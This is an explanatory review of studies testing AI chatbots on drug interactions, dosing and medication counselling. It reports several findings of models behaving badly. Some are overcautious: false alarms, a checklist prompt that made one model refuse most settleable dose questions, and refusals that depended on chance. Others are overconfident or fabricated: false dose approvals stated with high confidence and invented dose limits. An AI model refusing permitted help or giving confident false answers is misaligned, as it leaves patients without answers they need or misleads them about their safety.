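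Doctors have learned to discount such warnings. The same paper cites research in which clinicians overrode up to 90% of even high-severity alerts. Patients may well start ignoring warnings too after a few unnecessary trips to the pharmacy.

### Databases that disagree

All these scores assume that a database, or experts who consulted one, is correct. In *Discordance in Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts for Antidotes*, Yaowaluk, Tangpanithandee and colleagues checked 50 common medicines and 38 antidotes in two databases, Micromedex and WebMD. Of the 154 interacting pairs they found, Micromedex listed 100 and WebMD 118, and only 64 appeared in both. Agreement on severity was slightly worse than chance (kappa −0.126, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For example, Micromedex listed flumazenil, an antidote to sedatives, as contraindicated with the sedative alprazolam, while WebMD did not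 list the pair.

The team also asked two models from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide the severity grades of 19 serious interactions. Where the databases disagreed, both models always chose the more severe grade. The prompt had told them to favour the more severe rating when in doubt, so this result mainly shows that they followed instructions, although the ClinicalKey paper cites it as a sign that AI inflates severity.

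Databases also disagree about everyday medicines. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran 130 prescriptions containing blood thinners through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Of 1,143 interacting pairs, 107 appeared in all three databases and 799 in only one. Micromedex rated the interaction between the blood thinner apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac as major, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor. Phan and colleagues found even less overlap for herbal medicines, with only 0.7% of interactions appearing in all four of their databases.

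The blood-thinner counts can be used to score one database as if it were a chatbot. Micromedex listed 414 pairs and Lexicomp 582, with 235 in common. Measured against Lexicomp, Micromedex has a sensitivity of 40%, and 43% of its warnings are false alarms. For comparison, 48% of GPT-5's alerts in the Turkish study had no match in UpToDate. The comparison is rough because Micromedex was listing interactions of every severity, while GPT-5 was supposed to report only serious ones. But a good part of what these studies count as model error could equally be disagreement between respectable references.

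Pharmacists don't match the references perfectly either. *Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients* (Sivakumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pharmacist-led review of 39 patients' charts was 85.9% accurate against the British National Formulary, the standard British drug reference. A specialised medical model, Katana AI, reached 93.6%, and ChatGPT did substantially worse than both.

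A model can use disagreement between drug interaction databases to decide how to respond. If they all list a combination as one to avoid, the model can firmly advise against it. If their severity ratings range from minor to major, the right advice probably depends on the patient's other risks, and the model should ask about those or hand off to a pharmacist.

### Newer models

The GPT-5 results are already dated, as OpenAI has replaced that model more than once. Later tests suggest large gains, although they measure broader safety, not just interactions. In *RxSafeBench* (2025), the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got only 38% of interaction cases right in simulated consultations. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in realistic conversations with patients, the best agents had passed 97–99% of conversations on clinical safety by July 2026. For example, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 declined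 a request for the opioid oxycodone because the patient's record showed treatment with buprenorphine, which blocks other opioids and can bring on withdrawal.

That agent had a record to read, which an ordinary chat lacks. The pass rate is also a poor measure of false alarms, because the weaker agents could pass while giving safe but generic advice. *PatientAgentBench* therefore might not penalize a chatbot that sent too many people to a pharmacist.

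*MedGuardBench* (November 2026) includes safe cases as well as unsafe ones. In one of its sets, the unsafe cases include 161 major interactions, and the safe patients are matched to the unsafe ones by age and number of medicines, so a model can't do well by flagging every older person who takes many medicines. Qwen models, a Chinese open-weight family, largely failed without special training, while specially trained models found most of the hazards. These models are small by current standards, so their failure is weak evidence about the leading chatbots.

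Models seem to be worse at deciding what to do about a medication problem than at spotting that one exists. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on real British patient records. The model flagged every patient who had a medication problem and correctly cleared 83.1% of those who didn't, but it identified all the problems and the right actions in only 46.9% of patients. A model with these results would be a poor prescriber but useful for deciding when to hand off to a pharmacist.

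### Which questions a model can settle

Some developers would hand off nearly all interaction questions. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) evaluates a psychiatry model, MIND, that generally could not answer such questions, and argues that this is appropriate because most answers depend heavily on the patient. That is a fair argument for someone on three psychiatric drugs, but applying it to everyone would send a healthy adult to a clinician to ask whether they can take paracetamol with amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. They can, at the packet dose, and a current model can tell them so after checking what else they take.

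Answering is reasonable when the user has identified both products, both are common, the references agree, and the person taking them has no relevant illness. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, a review, reports that models do well on common interactions but fail on rare ones and on guidance published after their training. A new drug, or a herb that no database lists, is therefore a reason to hand off.

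A model can also advise against some drugs without handing off to a pharmacist. For example, it can safely tell someone on apixaban not to take ibuprofen for a headache, even though databases might differ on how severe the interaction is, because the person doesn't need ibuprofen in particular and loses little if the warning is excessive. A pharmacist can help them choose another painkiller if the obvious alternative doesn't suit them.

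A false alarm is more dangerous when the person already takes both medicines on prescription. After doctors put a stent in a heart artery, they often prescribe aspirin and clopidogrel together. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, but stopping either medicine could let a clot form in the stent. When a model flags a possible problem between two prescribed medicines, it should tell the user not to stop either one because of the warning, and to speak to the pharmacist or prescriber before the next dose.

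Three features should prompt a hand-off even when the model seems confident:

- **A narrow safety margin.** With lithium, warfarin or digoxin, the dose that works is close to the dose that harms. Ibuprofen, for instance, can push lithium to toxic levels. Even a C grade is a reason to involve a human here, because "monitor" often means a blood test that somebody has to order and read.
- **Several drugs.** False alarms add up over a long list. If a model wrongly flagged just 2% of harmless pairs, and its errors were independent, the 45 pairs among ten harmless medicines would still set off at least one false alarm about 60% of the time. Checking pair by pair can also miss three drugs that each add a little to the same risk, such as bleeding.
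- **Organ impairment.** Weak kidneys or a damaged liver can let a drug build up, so a combination that is fine for most people may not be fine for this one. The kidneys also affect the dose itself.

Inconsistent answers are another warning sign, and software can detect them. In the study by Henry and colleagues, GPT-4o gave more than one answer to 33 of the 83 lists when working from memory. A chatbot could run the same list through the model several times in the background and hand off when the answers differ. It should then give the user the full list of products to read out, so that the pharmacist doesn't have to start again.

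## Doses: applying the rule and noticing what is missing

The packet gives the rule for a dose question in numbers: how much to take at once, how long to wait between doses, and how much to take in 24 hours. This makes dose questions look easier than interaction questions, but a model still has to apply those numbers to what the user has typed and notice when the user has left out something that matters.

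The most direct test of this is DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question five times. They took 145 of the questions from Reddit, adapted 77 from existing datasets and wrote 8 themselves. They first posted the paper in June 2026, and the results below come from a later revision.

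### YES, NO and AMBIGUOUS

Two annotators compared each question with the American packet labels. They marked it YES if the rules permit the dose, NO if the dose breaks at least one rule, and AMBIGUOUS if a necessary fact is missing or the question needs clinical judgement. They agreed on 222 of the 230 questions, and the final set has 74 YES, 114 NO and 42 AMBIGUOUS.

They assumed a healthy adult unless the question suggested otherwise, and a missing fact counted only if it could change the answer. For example, someone who asks about taking 1,500 mg of paracetamol at once gets a NO whatever they took earlier, because the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) notes that few tests of models check whether missing information could still change the conclusion, so it is a strength of DoseBench that it does.

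A dose has to pass several checks, including its size, the time since the last dose and the 24-hour total. Extra Strength Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol, comes in 500 mg caplets, with a limit of two caplets every six hours and six (3,000 mg) in 24 hours. Suppose someone takes two at 8 am, 2 pm and 8 pm, and wants two more at 2 am. The size and timing are fine, but the 24-hour total would be 4,000 mg, so the answer is NO. It becomes YES at 8 am, when the first dose drops out of the 24-hour window. Under the British limit of 4,000 mg, the 2 am dose would be allowed.

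### 2,000 mg twice a day

One Reddit user asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. The checks go like this:

1. **24-hour total.** 2 × 2,000 mg = 4,000 mg, which just meets the general daily limit.
2. **Interval.** Two doses a day, evenly spaced, are 12 hours apart, which is long enough.
3. **Single dose.** 2,000 mg is twice the 1,000 mg limit.

A dose that fails any one check should get a NO. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, checked only the daily total and answered YES, a false approval, with a confidence of 9 out of 10. When asked about taking 1,500 mg at once, it correctly cited the 1,000 mg limit and rejected the dose, again with a confidence of 9. So the model could state the single-dose limit but didn't apply it when the user had mentioned a daily total.

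Even a correct NO would be an incomplete reply here. Under the North American poison centre thresholds, someone who has taken 4 g a day for more than 48 hours should go to hospital. The chatbot has to ask when this user started, because if it was three days ago, they need a hand-off as well as a correction. DoseBench scores only the decision about the dose, so it can't show whether a model would ask.

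### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Kousar and colleagues counted each model's most common answer across its five tries. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Prohibited doses rejected | Ambiguous cases recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 28.9 | 64.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0 | 14.0 | 71.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8 | 24.6 | 71.1 | 16.7 |
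| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | 60.5 | 29.8 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6 | 36.0 | 55.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2 | 22.8 | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8 | 14.9 | 48.2 | 78.6 |

A program that always answered NO would score 49.6%, so none of these models did very well. But the accuracy column leaves out most of what matters for safety. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini differ by about one percentage point in accuracy, yet Qwen2.5-14B approved 16 of the 114 prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini approved 55. The tradeoff was that Qwen2.5-14B approved only 16 of the 74 permitted doses, compared with 65 for GPT-4o-mini.

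GPT-5.6-terra has almost the same false approval rate as Qwen2.5-14B, but its other answers differ. It approved 17 of the prohibited doses, correctly rejected 55, and called most of the remaining 42 ambiguous. Calling a prohibited dose ambiguous is much better than approving it, but a user with the tablets in hand needs to be told "don't take these". Sending that user to a pharmacist instead would be over-referral, because the answer is already on the packet. A false approval rate, like sensitivity, should therefore be reported with a second figure.

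Repeating the question can catch some errors in interaction checks, but it doesn't help much here. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer 93.6% of the time but was right on only 54.8% of questions. For all eight models, consistency exceeded accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. Many of their errors stayed the same when the question was repeated, so asking again would not reveal them.

### What a checklist and a label changed

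Kousar and colleagues then tried adding help to the prompt. One version had a single extra sentence, a checklist telling the model to check the drug's strength, the proposed dose, earlier doses, elapsed time, the 24-hour total and any missing information. Another supplied the facts from the packet labels. A last version had both. The results for the two newest models, again in percentages, were:

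| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous cases recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Standard | 62.2 | 22.8 | 69.0 |
| | Checklist | 30.9 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| | Label facts | 65.7 | 28.9 | 33.3 |
| | Both | 60.4 | 14.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Standard | 54.8 | 14.9 | 78.6 |
| | Checklist | 42.6 | 5.3 | 95.2 |
| | Label facts | 67.0 | 14.9 | 66.7 |
| | Both | 62.2 | 12.3 | 76.2 |

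With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini became cautious about nearly everything. It approved no prohibited doses and recognized 40 of the 42 ambiguous cases, but it correctly answered only 31 of the 188 questions that the rules could settle. A developer could truthfully advertise that this chatbot never approved a prohibited dose, even though it would be close to useless to someone with a headache.

With the checklist, all eight models gave fewer false approvals and recognized more ambiguous cases, but four became less accurate. Label facts raised accuracy for all eight, but six became worse at recognizing missing information. GPT-5.4-mini recognized 14 ambiguous cases, down from 29, and its false approvals rose from 26 to 33. Perhaps a model given the rule tends to complete the calculation by filling in the missing time or strength itself. This is a guess, and the effect may also depend on the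 one fact sheet the team used.

For these two models, the combined prompt looks like the best of the four. It reduced GPT-5.4-mini's false approvals to 17 and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Seventeen is still a lot, and reducing that number much further without blanket caution probably takes training rather than another sentence in the prompt.

### Confidence when wrong

GPT-5.6-terra's stated confidence hardly dropped on the questions the model got wrong. It averaged 9.2 out of 10 on correct answers and 8.6 on wrong ones, so it was little help in identifying errors.

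Kousar and colleagues measured calibration using expected calibration error. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The eight models scored between 0.234 and 0.405, where zero is perfect, so their stated confidence was off by 23 to 41 percentage points on average. For the five open-weight models, the team also measured the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, which was less well calibrated, with errors of 0.331 to 0.450. A chatbot that answered whenever one of these models showed high confidence would let most of the errors through.

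### How far the results reach

DoseBench covers two drugs and adults who follow American labels. The questions aren't a random sample of what people ask, so a false approval rate of 15% on DoseBench doesn't mean that 15% of prohibited doses get approved in ordinary use.

The models are a bigger limitation. Five of the eight are small or mid-sized open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, and none is a flagship. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship of its series and Terra as a balanced model for everyday work. The team also ran GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra with reasoning effort set to "none", the lowest of the six settings that *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* lists for the GPT-5.6 models. Reasoning should help a model check three limits against a list of earlier doses. The best current chatbots would presumably do better, but DoseBench doesn't measure how much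 better.

### Leaving the sum to a calculator

Kousar and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that searched each question for the drug, dose and times, then applied the packet rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, mostly because it couldn't extract the timing, and it got 13 of those right. It was a weak comparison because it never checked the single-dose limit. But its failure suggests that the hard part is reading a message like "had two around lunch, then some of the cold stuff", and language models do this far better than a program that looks for fixed patterns.

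Early chatbots were poor at the arithmetic as well. In a 2024 poster, Campbell and Kalabalik reported that all 11 AI tools could convert a dose, but only one calculated the right dose of the antibiotic gentamicin and none calculated the right dose of vancomycin. The usual mistakes were choosing the wrong body weight and the wrong formula. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Educational Potential of Generative AI Models*, from December 2025, found that GPT-4o answered 97.5% of questions about treatments correctly but only 67.5% of calculations, while Gemini 2.5 answered 70% of the calculations correctly. In *Accuracy and Teachability of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Solving Pharmaceutical Calculations*, Satheesh Kumar and Bharathi (2026) tested five free chatbots on 35 questions, and the chatbots scored 69% to 89%. The paper doesn't name them, so the result is hard to use.

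Much of this weakness disappears when the model is given the formula. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) splits each task in a popular test of medical calculations into three steps: finding the right values in the patient's story, recalling the formula, and doing the arithmetic. Supplying the formula raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, would reach 95% to 97% with the formula and tools. He also found more than 20 errors in the test's own calculators, so some earlier models had lost marks for correct answers.

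Code can take over the last step. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained three small models to pick out the values and write a short script, which a computer then ran. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. A chatbot for dose questions could work the same way. The language model would turn the conversation into a list of doses and times, and ordinary software would check the list against the label. The software would also detect blank entries, which models were less careful about when given only the label facts.

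Children's doses need the same care with inputs because they often depend on weight. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini on finding errors in 60 children's prescriptions, in two languages. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and all four tools were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60 prescriptions.

### Warnings that don't apply

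Models can also apply a rule to someone it doesn't cover. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on pairs of cases where changing one fact decides whether a safety rule applies.

One of their rules concerns tramadol, an opioid painkiller. Older adults need a lower dose of the immediate-release form when their creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 ml a minute. In one case, a 73-year-old man had a clearance of 52, so the rule did not apply to him. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, mentioned this figure and identified the right answer, but then rejected it on the general ground that tramadol can build up in people with weak kidneys.

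On average, the models were right in 57.7% of cases where a changed fact made a rule apply, and in 37.1% of cases where it stopped a rule from applying. Wrong answers in the second group usually mentioned the decisive fact but did not apply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, at 74.6% and 77.9%, but got both cases in a pair right only 48.3% of the time.

These errors are the opposite of the false approvals in DoseBench. A likely reason is that "tramadol" and "weak kidneys" often appear together in medical text, while "2,000 mg twice a day" doesn't look alarming until someone checks the single dose. A chatbot could therefore approve a paracetamol overdose and, in the next chat, send a tramadol user to the prescriber for a dose cut they don't need.

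### When the kidneys are failing

Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, asked four chatbots whether any doses needed adjusting in the discharge medicines of 100 patients on a German geriatric ward, who had 11 drugs each on average. They asked in English and German and repeated every question eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers. They scored each answer for quality and, separately, for the harm it could do if a doctor followed it.

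Quality scores fell as kidney disease became more advanced. The correlation with disease stage was −0.215 for ChatGPT, −0.258 for Copilot and −0.357 for Scite, a research tool. These are weak to moderate effects on a scale where −1 is a perfect decline. A lower score doesn't always mean a worse dose, because 8 of the 21 points are for citing sources and for how suitable those sources are. The harm ratings are more worrying because they leave out citations and rose more clearly with kidney disease (correlations of 0.396 to 0.476), though most of the possible harm was mild.

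Scores also tended to fall as the number of medicines rose, but the decline was statistically significant only for Scite. Only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure, so the study has the least data on the patients in the most danger. It is also old, since the team collected the answers in October 2024 from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Newer models still have this problem. *Frontier Large Language Models for Comprehensive Medication Review in CKD Patients* tested five models in April and May 2026 on 50 fictional patients with chronic kidney disease, each taking 8 to 12 medicines. The rate of safety-critical omissions ranged from 22% to 48% across models. Together, the models caught only a third of the drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Fabrication rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 54% for DeepSeek R1,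 and a fabricated dose limit would be particularly hazardous.

*Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* (Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny, 2026) points out that laboratories usually report kidney function scaled to a standard body size, while dosing depends on the person's actual kidney function. For example, a small woman might have a body surface area of 1.4 square metres and a reported value of 35. The standard is 1.73 square metres, so her actual value is about 35 × 1.4 ÷ 1.73 = 28. If the dose changes below 30, a chatbot that uses the reported value will get her dose wrong, and she will have no reason to suspect it.

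For very sick patients there may be no settled rule. Between July and September 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026, *User Beware*) asked the free versions of six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three invented hospital patients with sudden kidney injury, two of them on continuous dialysis. Agreement with the doses the team had derived from the literature ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. When the same person repeated a question to ChatGPT, the daily dose varied by 469% on average. Across all six chatbots, only 37% of answers mentioned any uncertainty. Experts often give a range for such patients, and nobody should choose these doses from a chat.

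### Answer, ask or hand off

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats answering, asking for a missing fact and deferring as competing actions. DoseBench's AMBIGUOUS label combines the last two. It covers both someone who forgot to say when they took their last dose and someone asking about a side effect, which no dosing rule can settle. The name is also a little misleading, because most people who ask about another dose are clear about what they want to know. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reserves "ambiguous" for requests with more than one meaning, and calls a request "underspecified" when its meaning is clear but a fact about the case is missing.

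The model can use the annotators' rule to choose, by working out the answer for every plausible value of the missing fact. If the answer is always the same, as it is for 1,500 mg at once, the packet rule is enough to answer the question, and the model should give that answer.

If the answer depends on a fact the user can supply, the model should ask for it. In one DoseBench question, someone has taken 500 mg of paracetamol, got too little relief and wants another 500 mg. The annotators labelled it AMBIGUOUS because the user doesn't say when they took the first tablet. A pharmacist might be less concerned, since two such tablets make one ordinary adult dose, provided the person has taken nothing else. Asking "When did you take it, and what else have you had since yesterday?" would address both the packet rule and the pharmacist's concern about other doses.

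Asking follow-up questions is harder for models than it sounds. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* cites earlier work, MediQ, in which models made worse diagnoses when told directly to ask them. A model that asks about everything also has the checklist problem, but with questions instead of refusals.

Clinical judgement is needed when the model has the relevant facts and the packet rule still doesn't fit. Someone with advanced kidney disease who asks how much of a new prescription to take may know their exact latest blood result, but more questions from the chatbot won't replace a prescriber who knows why they are taking the drug. Clinical judgement is also needed when the user can't supply a missing fact. If they don't know how many tablets they have taken today, the model should tell them to take no more and to immediately call a poison centre or their country's equivalent.

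## Counselling and general questions about medicines

Many questions about medicines don't involve a calculation or a second drug. Someone starting a cholesterol tablet may want to know what it does, when to take it and whether it will make their muscles ache. The leaflet covers all of this, but a pharmacist dispensing the tablets can also tailor the information to the person, which pharmacists call counselling.

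Counselling starts with finding out what the person already knows, since someone who has taken a drug for years needs different advice from someone opening their first box. The pharmacist then chooses the most important points to explain. The leaflet for methotrexate lists dozens of side effects, but a person with arthritis most needs to hear that they should take it once a week, because people have died after taking it every day. The pharmacist can check that the person has understood by asking which day they plan to take it.

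Counselling also means noticing a concern behind a question. A person who asks whether the antidepressant sertraline causes weight gain may be curious, or may have stopped taking it last week. If the chatbot asks "Is that something you've noticed?", the answer could show that the person needs to speak to the prescriber.

*Using AI to build confidence in health communication* (Carl, 2026) describes pharmacy students at the University of Georgia who practise counselling with chatbots that play the patient. Researchers who test chatbots in the pharmacist's role have mostly asked a single question and graded the reply for factual accuracy. Most of the evidence below therefore covers factual accuracy, which is only part of counselling.

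### The first tests

Results from 2023 are now out of date, though people still quote them. In *Appropriateness of ChatGPT as a resource for medication-related questions*, Grossman, Zerilli and Nathan (2024) gave the free version of ChatGPT 39 real questions that had come to Long Island University's drug information service. They judged 10 answers satisfactory, meaning direct, accurate, complete and relevant. Among the other 29 answers, 11 did not address the question directly, 11 were inaccurate and 12 were incomplete, with some failing in more than one way.

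The best-known error appears in *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023), a press release from ASHP, the American society of hospital pharmacists. Taking the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid with verapamil, a blood pressure drug, can lower blood pressure too far, but ChatGPT replied that nobody had reported an interaction between them. Newer models miss fewer interactions but raise many false alarms.

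The 26% success rate is a poor guide to how well even that old model would answer patients' questions, because six of the 39 questions were about compounding or formulation, which few patients ask about. In *Assessing accuracy of ChatGPT in response to questions*, van Nuland also found 26% of answers correct and complete, on questions from Dutch hospital pharmacists. Only 10% of those answers stayed consistent when the researchers generated them again.

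### Fifty drugs and ten questions

*Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, by Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues, tested Microsoft's Copilot in April 2023, when it was part of the Bing search engine. The researchers asked it ten common patient questions about each of the 50 drugs most prescribed to American outpatients. They split the 500 answers into single statements and compared them with the patient pages of the website drugs.com.

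Completeness was the share of the reference statements that appeared in Copilot's answer, and accuracy was the share of those matching statements that were true. A missing warning lowered completeness but did not affect accuracy. On average, answers were 76.7% complete and 88.7% accurate. The median was 100% for both, so the typical answer was complete and accurate, and a minority were poor. On one of the ten questions, average completeness was 22.7%.

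The team in this study picked 20 of the 500 answers for being inaccurate, incomplete or possibly dangerous, and seven experts rated them for harm. Of the experts' ratings, 22% were for severe harm or death and another 42% for mild or moderate harm. These shares don't apply to all 500 answers. If the other 480 were all harmless, the severe share would be equivalent to about 4 answers in 500, or just under 1%. Nobody rated those 480, so the true figure could be higher.

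Copilot also gave answers that did not match the question. When the team asked whether a drug interacted with other drugs, it sometimes answered yes and then listed diseases. When they asked whether people with kidney failure could take hydrochlorothiazide, it discussed using the drug to treat kidney failure.

Copilot's reply about simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, was more a failure of counselling than of fact. It stated that 295 drugs interact with simvastatin and that some interactions can be life-threatening. A pharmacist would name the few that matter most, such as the antibiotic clarithromycin, and ask whether the person takes any of them. Andrikyan and colleagues worry that answers like Copilot's could frighten people into stopping their treatment. They propose a mandatory disclaimer that the chatbot doesn't replace professional advice, but this stock line wouldn't help a frightened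 simvastatin user decide what to do tonight.

### Good scores with serious gaps

By 2025 the scores looked much better. *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems* (2025) tested eight systems on 48 questions in Chinese on 20 February 2025. The questions covered medication consultation, patient education, prescription checks and full case analyses, and six pharmacists marked the answers out of 10. Average scores ranged from 7.3 for Baidu's ERNIE Bot to 9.4 for DeepSeek-R1 on consultation questions, and from 8.4 to 9.5 on patient education.

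The marking scheme deducted three points for an inaccurate answer and two for an incomplete one, so a well-written answer could omit a vital warning and still score 8. The scores therefore don't rule out dangerous errors, and the team found several. Only two of the eight systems identified that ethambutol, a tuberculosis drug that can damage the optic nerve, was wrong for a patient with optic neuritis. Asked how to use a budesonide–formoterol inhaler, most systems gave instructions for a different device. The difference matters because many powder inhalers need a hard, fast breath, while sprays need a slow one. A pharmacist would ask to see the inhaler, and a chatbot could ask for a photo of it.

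In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, Pornwattanakavee and Leelakanok tested the three chatbots on 76 questions that members of the public had posted in Thai on medical websites and social media. They asked the questions on 1 March 2025, four from each of 19 categories. All three chatbots did best on general product information and did badly on children's medicines, supplements and identifying a drug. GPT-4o got all four general product information questions and all four side-effect questions fully right, but it was accurate on only about half of the whole set.

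High-risk answers were rare, but each of the three chatbots gave one in the pregnancy and breastfeeding category by failing to tell a user to use contraception while taking a medicine that requires it. The rest of each answer may have been true, and a reader would have had no way to see that this advice was missing. Asking again would not have helped, since the chatbots repeated their wrong answers when the pharmacists re-asked a sample of questions up to two weeks later.

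Improving the question can help prevent such omissions. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) imagine a 23-year-old woman who asks whether retinoid treatment for acne is safe. She may be thinking of dry skin, but the greatest danger of retinoid tablets is severe birth defects. The paper illustrates how a model could help her rewrite the question to include the facts that matter for safety. In a chat, the model could simply ask whether she is or might become pregnant.

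Chatbot answers about cancer tablets show the same gap between accuracy and completeness. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found Copilot and Gemini highly accurate but only moderately complete. The team asked each question three times, and for some questions Gemini refused to answer once, twice or all three times. Whether a patient was refused an answer could therefore depend on chance, which makes these refusals a poor way to decide when to hand off to a pharmacist.

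### New papers about old models

Recently published papers can describe much older chatbot answers. In *A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries*, published in August 2026, Yorkston, Borrie and Chin (2026) reported that answers from Copilot and Gemini were "typically suboptimal", but those answers dated from January and May 2024. The team took 20 questions from a New Zealand hospital service that advises on medicines and compared each chatbot answer with the service's own.

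In the first round, only 6 of the 40 answers were complete enough to act on with no risk of harm. Most of the rest were incomplete, but none carried a high risk. According to Yorkston and colleagues' conference abstract, the team rated 34 of the 40 as low risk, and 12 prompted the pharmacists to review their own answer. A chatbot can evidently be useful to an expert who can spot what is missing, but patients usually can't, so an incomplete answer rated low risk may not be low risk for someone reading it alone at home.

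*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared an even older model, ChatGPT-3.5, with doctors at a German drug information centre on 70 enquiries from 2023. Like the New Zealand questions, these enquiries came from professionals. All three blinded raters preferred the doctors' answers.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, tested models on 55 real questions about HIV medicines from a Beijing hospital. DeepSeek scored highest, at 4.47, and ChatGPT lowest, at 3.41. The questions were in Chinese, so this ranking may not hold in English.

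Newer tools still make factual errors. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence gave a dangerously high dose and misread research.

### A script with room to talk

*Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, January 2026) describes a prototype chatbot built only to counsel pharmacy customers who want an emergency contraceptive pill. Finnish pharmacies sell these pills without a prescription but have to give extra counselling. The team broke that counselling down into 35 goals and sub-goals, such as asking how long ago the customer had sex, checking for anything that rules out a pill, and explaining side effects.

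The first version followed a fixed script, so it covered every step but could not handle ordinary speech. For example, a customer might say "Crohn's" when the list of conditions uses the term "severe malabsorption disorder". Asthma matters only if the customer takes certain steroids for it, and few people would mention the steroids unprompted. A language model can make these connections, but without a script it may not ask about allergies.

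The prototype is designed to combine the benefits of both. One model talks to the customer, a second turns the customer's words into terms on the list, and a third looks up which pills are safe. A written specification gives each step a goal, a risk level from 1 to 5 and a rule for confirming that it is complete. The models look up conditions and allergies in a database rather than relying on memory, and the results can trigger a follow-up question. For example, if a customer mentions a starch allergy and the search finds both potato and corn starch, the system should ask which one.

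This didn't fully solve the problem, because the model sometimes carried on confidently when a conversation departed from the specification, and could skip a step. Sabel and colleagues have not formally evaluated the prototype, so there is no figure for how often this happens. They suggest that staff review a summary of the conversation at the checkout, which would be an unusually good hand-off because the customer has to go there anyway.

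Someone using a chatbot at home doesn't pass through a pharmacy checkout, where a pharmacist could step in, so the chatbot's script has to include the hand-off. For example, if no emergency contraceptive pill suits the user, the script should end by sending them promptly to a clinic, which can usually fit a copper coil up to five days after sex.

### Side effects of psychiatric drugs

A new symptom in someone taking a psychiatric drug may come from the drug, the illness or missed doses. *Lived Experience Not Found* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 239 Reddit posts about such drugs. Two doctors and a medical student decided that 133 of the posts described an adverse reaction. At first all three agreed on only 48% of the posts, so adverse reactions are hard for people to identify too.

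The models raised many false alarms. Claude 3 Opus was the most accurate without worked examples, at 77%, but it flagged a reaction in 42% of posts that described none. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 97%. Chandra and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead people to stop their treatment, and stopping some psychiatric drugs suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse.

One of the doctors then wrote a reply to each post that described a reaction. These replies followed a pattern close to good counselling. They opened with empathy, explained what might be wrong, asked for missing information, suggested ways to reduce the harm and closed with more questions. The models' replies matched the doctor's tone fairly well but were harder to read. In the best model, OpenBioLLM-70B, 70.86% of the suggestions agreed with the doctor's. Across all the models, many of the suggestions that didn't agree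 were general advice about diet and sleep.

That percentage covers only the suggestions a model made, so a reply with one sound suggestion would score 100% even if it didn't warn the person against stopping suddenly. The score could also be too low, because a sensible suggestion counted against the model if this one doctor hadn't mentioned it. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date, but these scoring problems would affect a test of newer models just as much.

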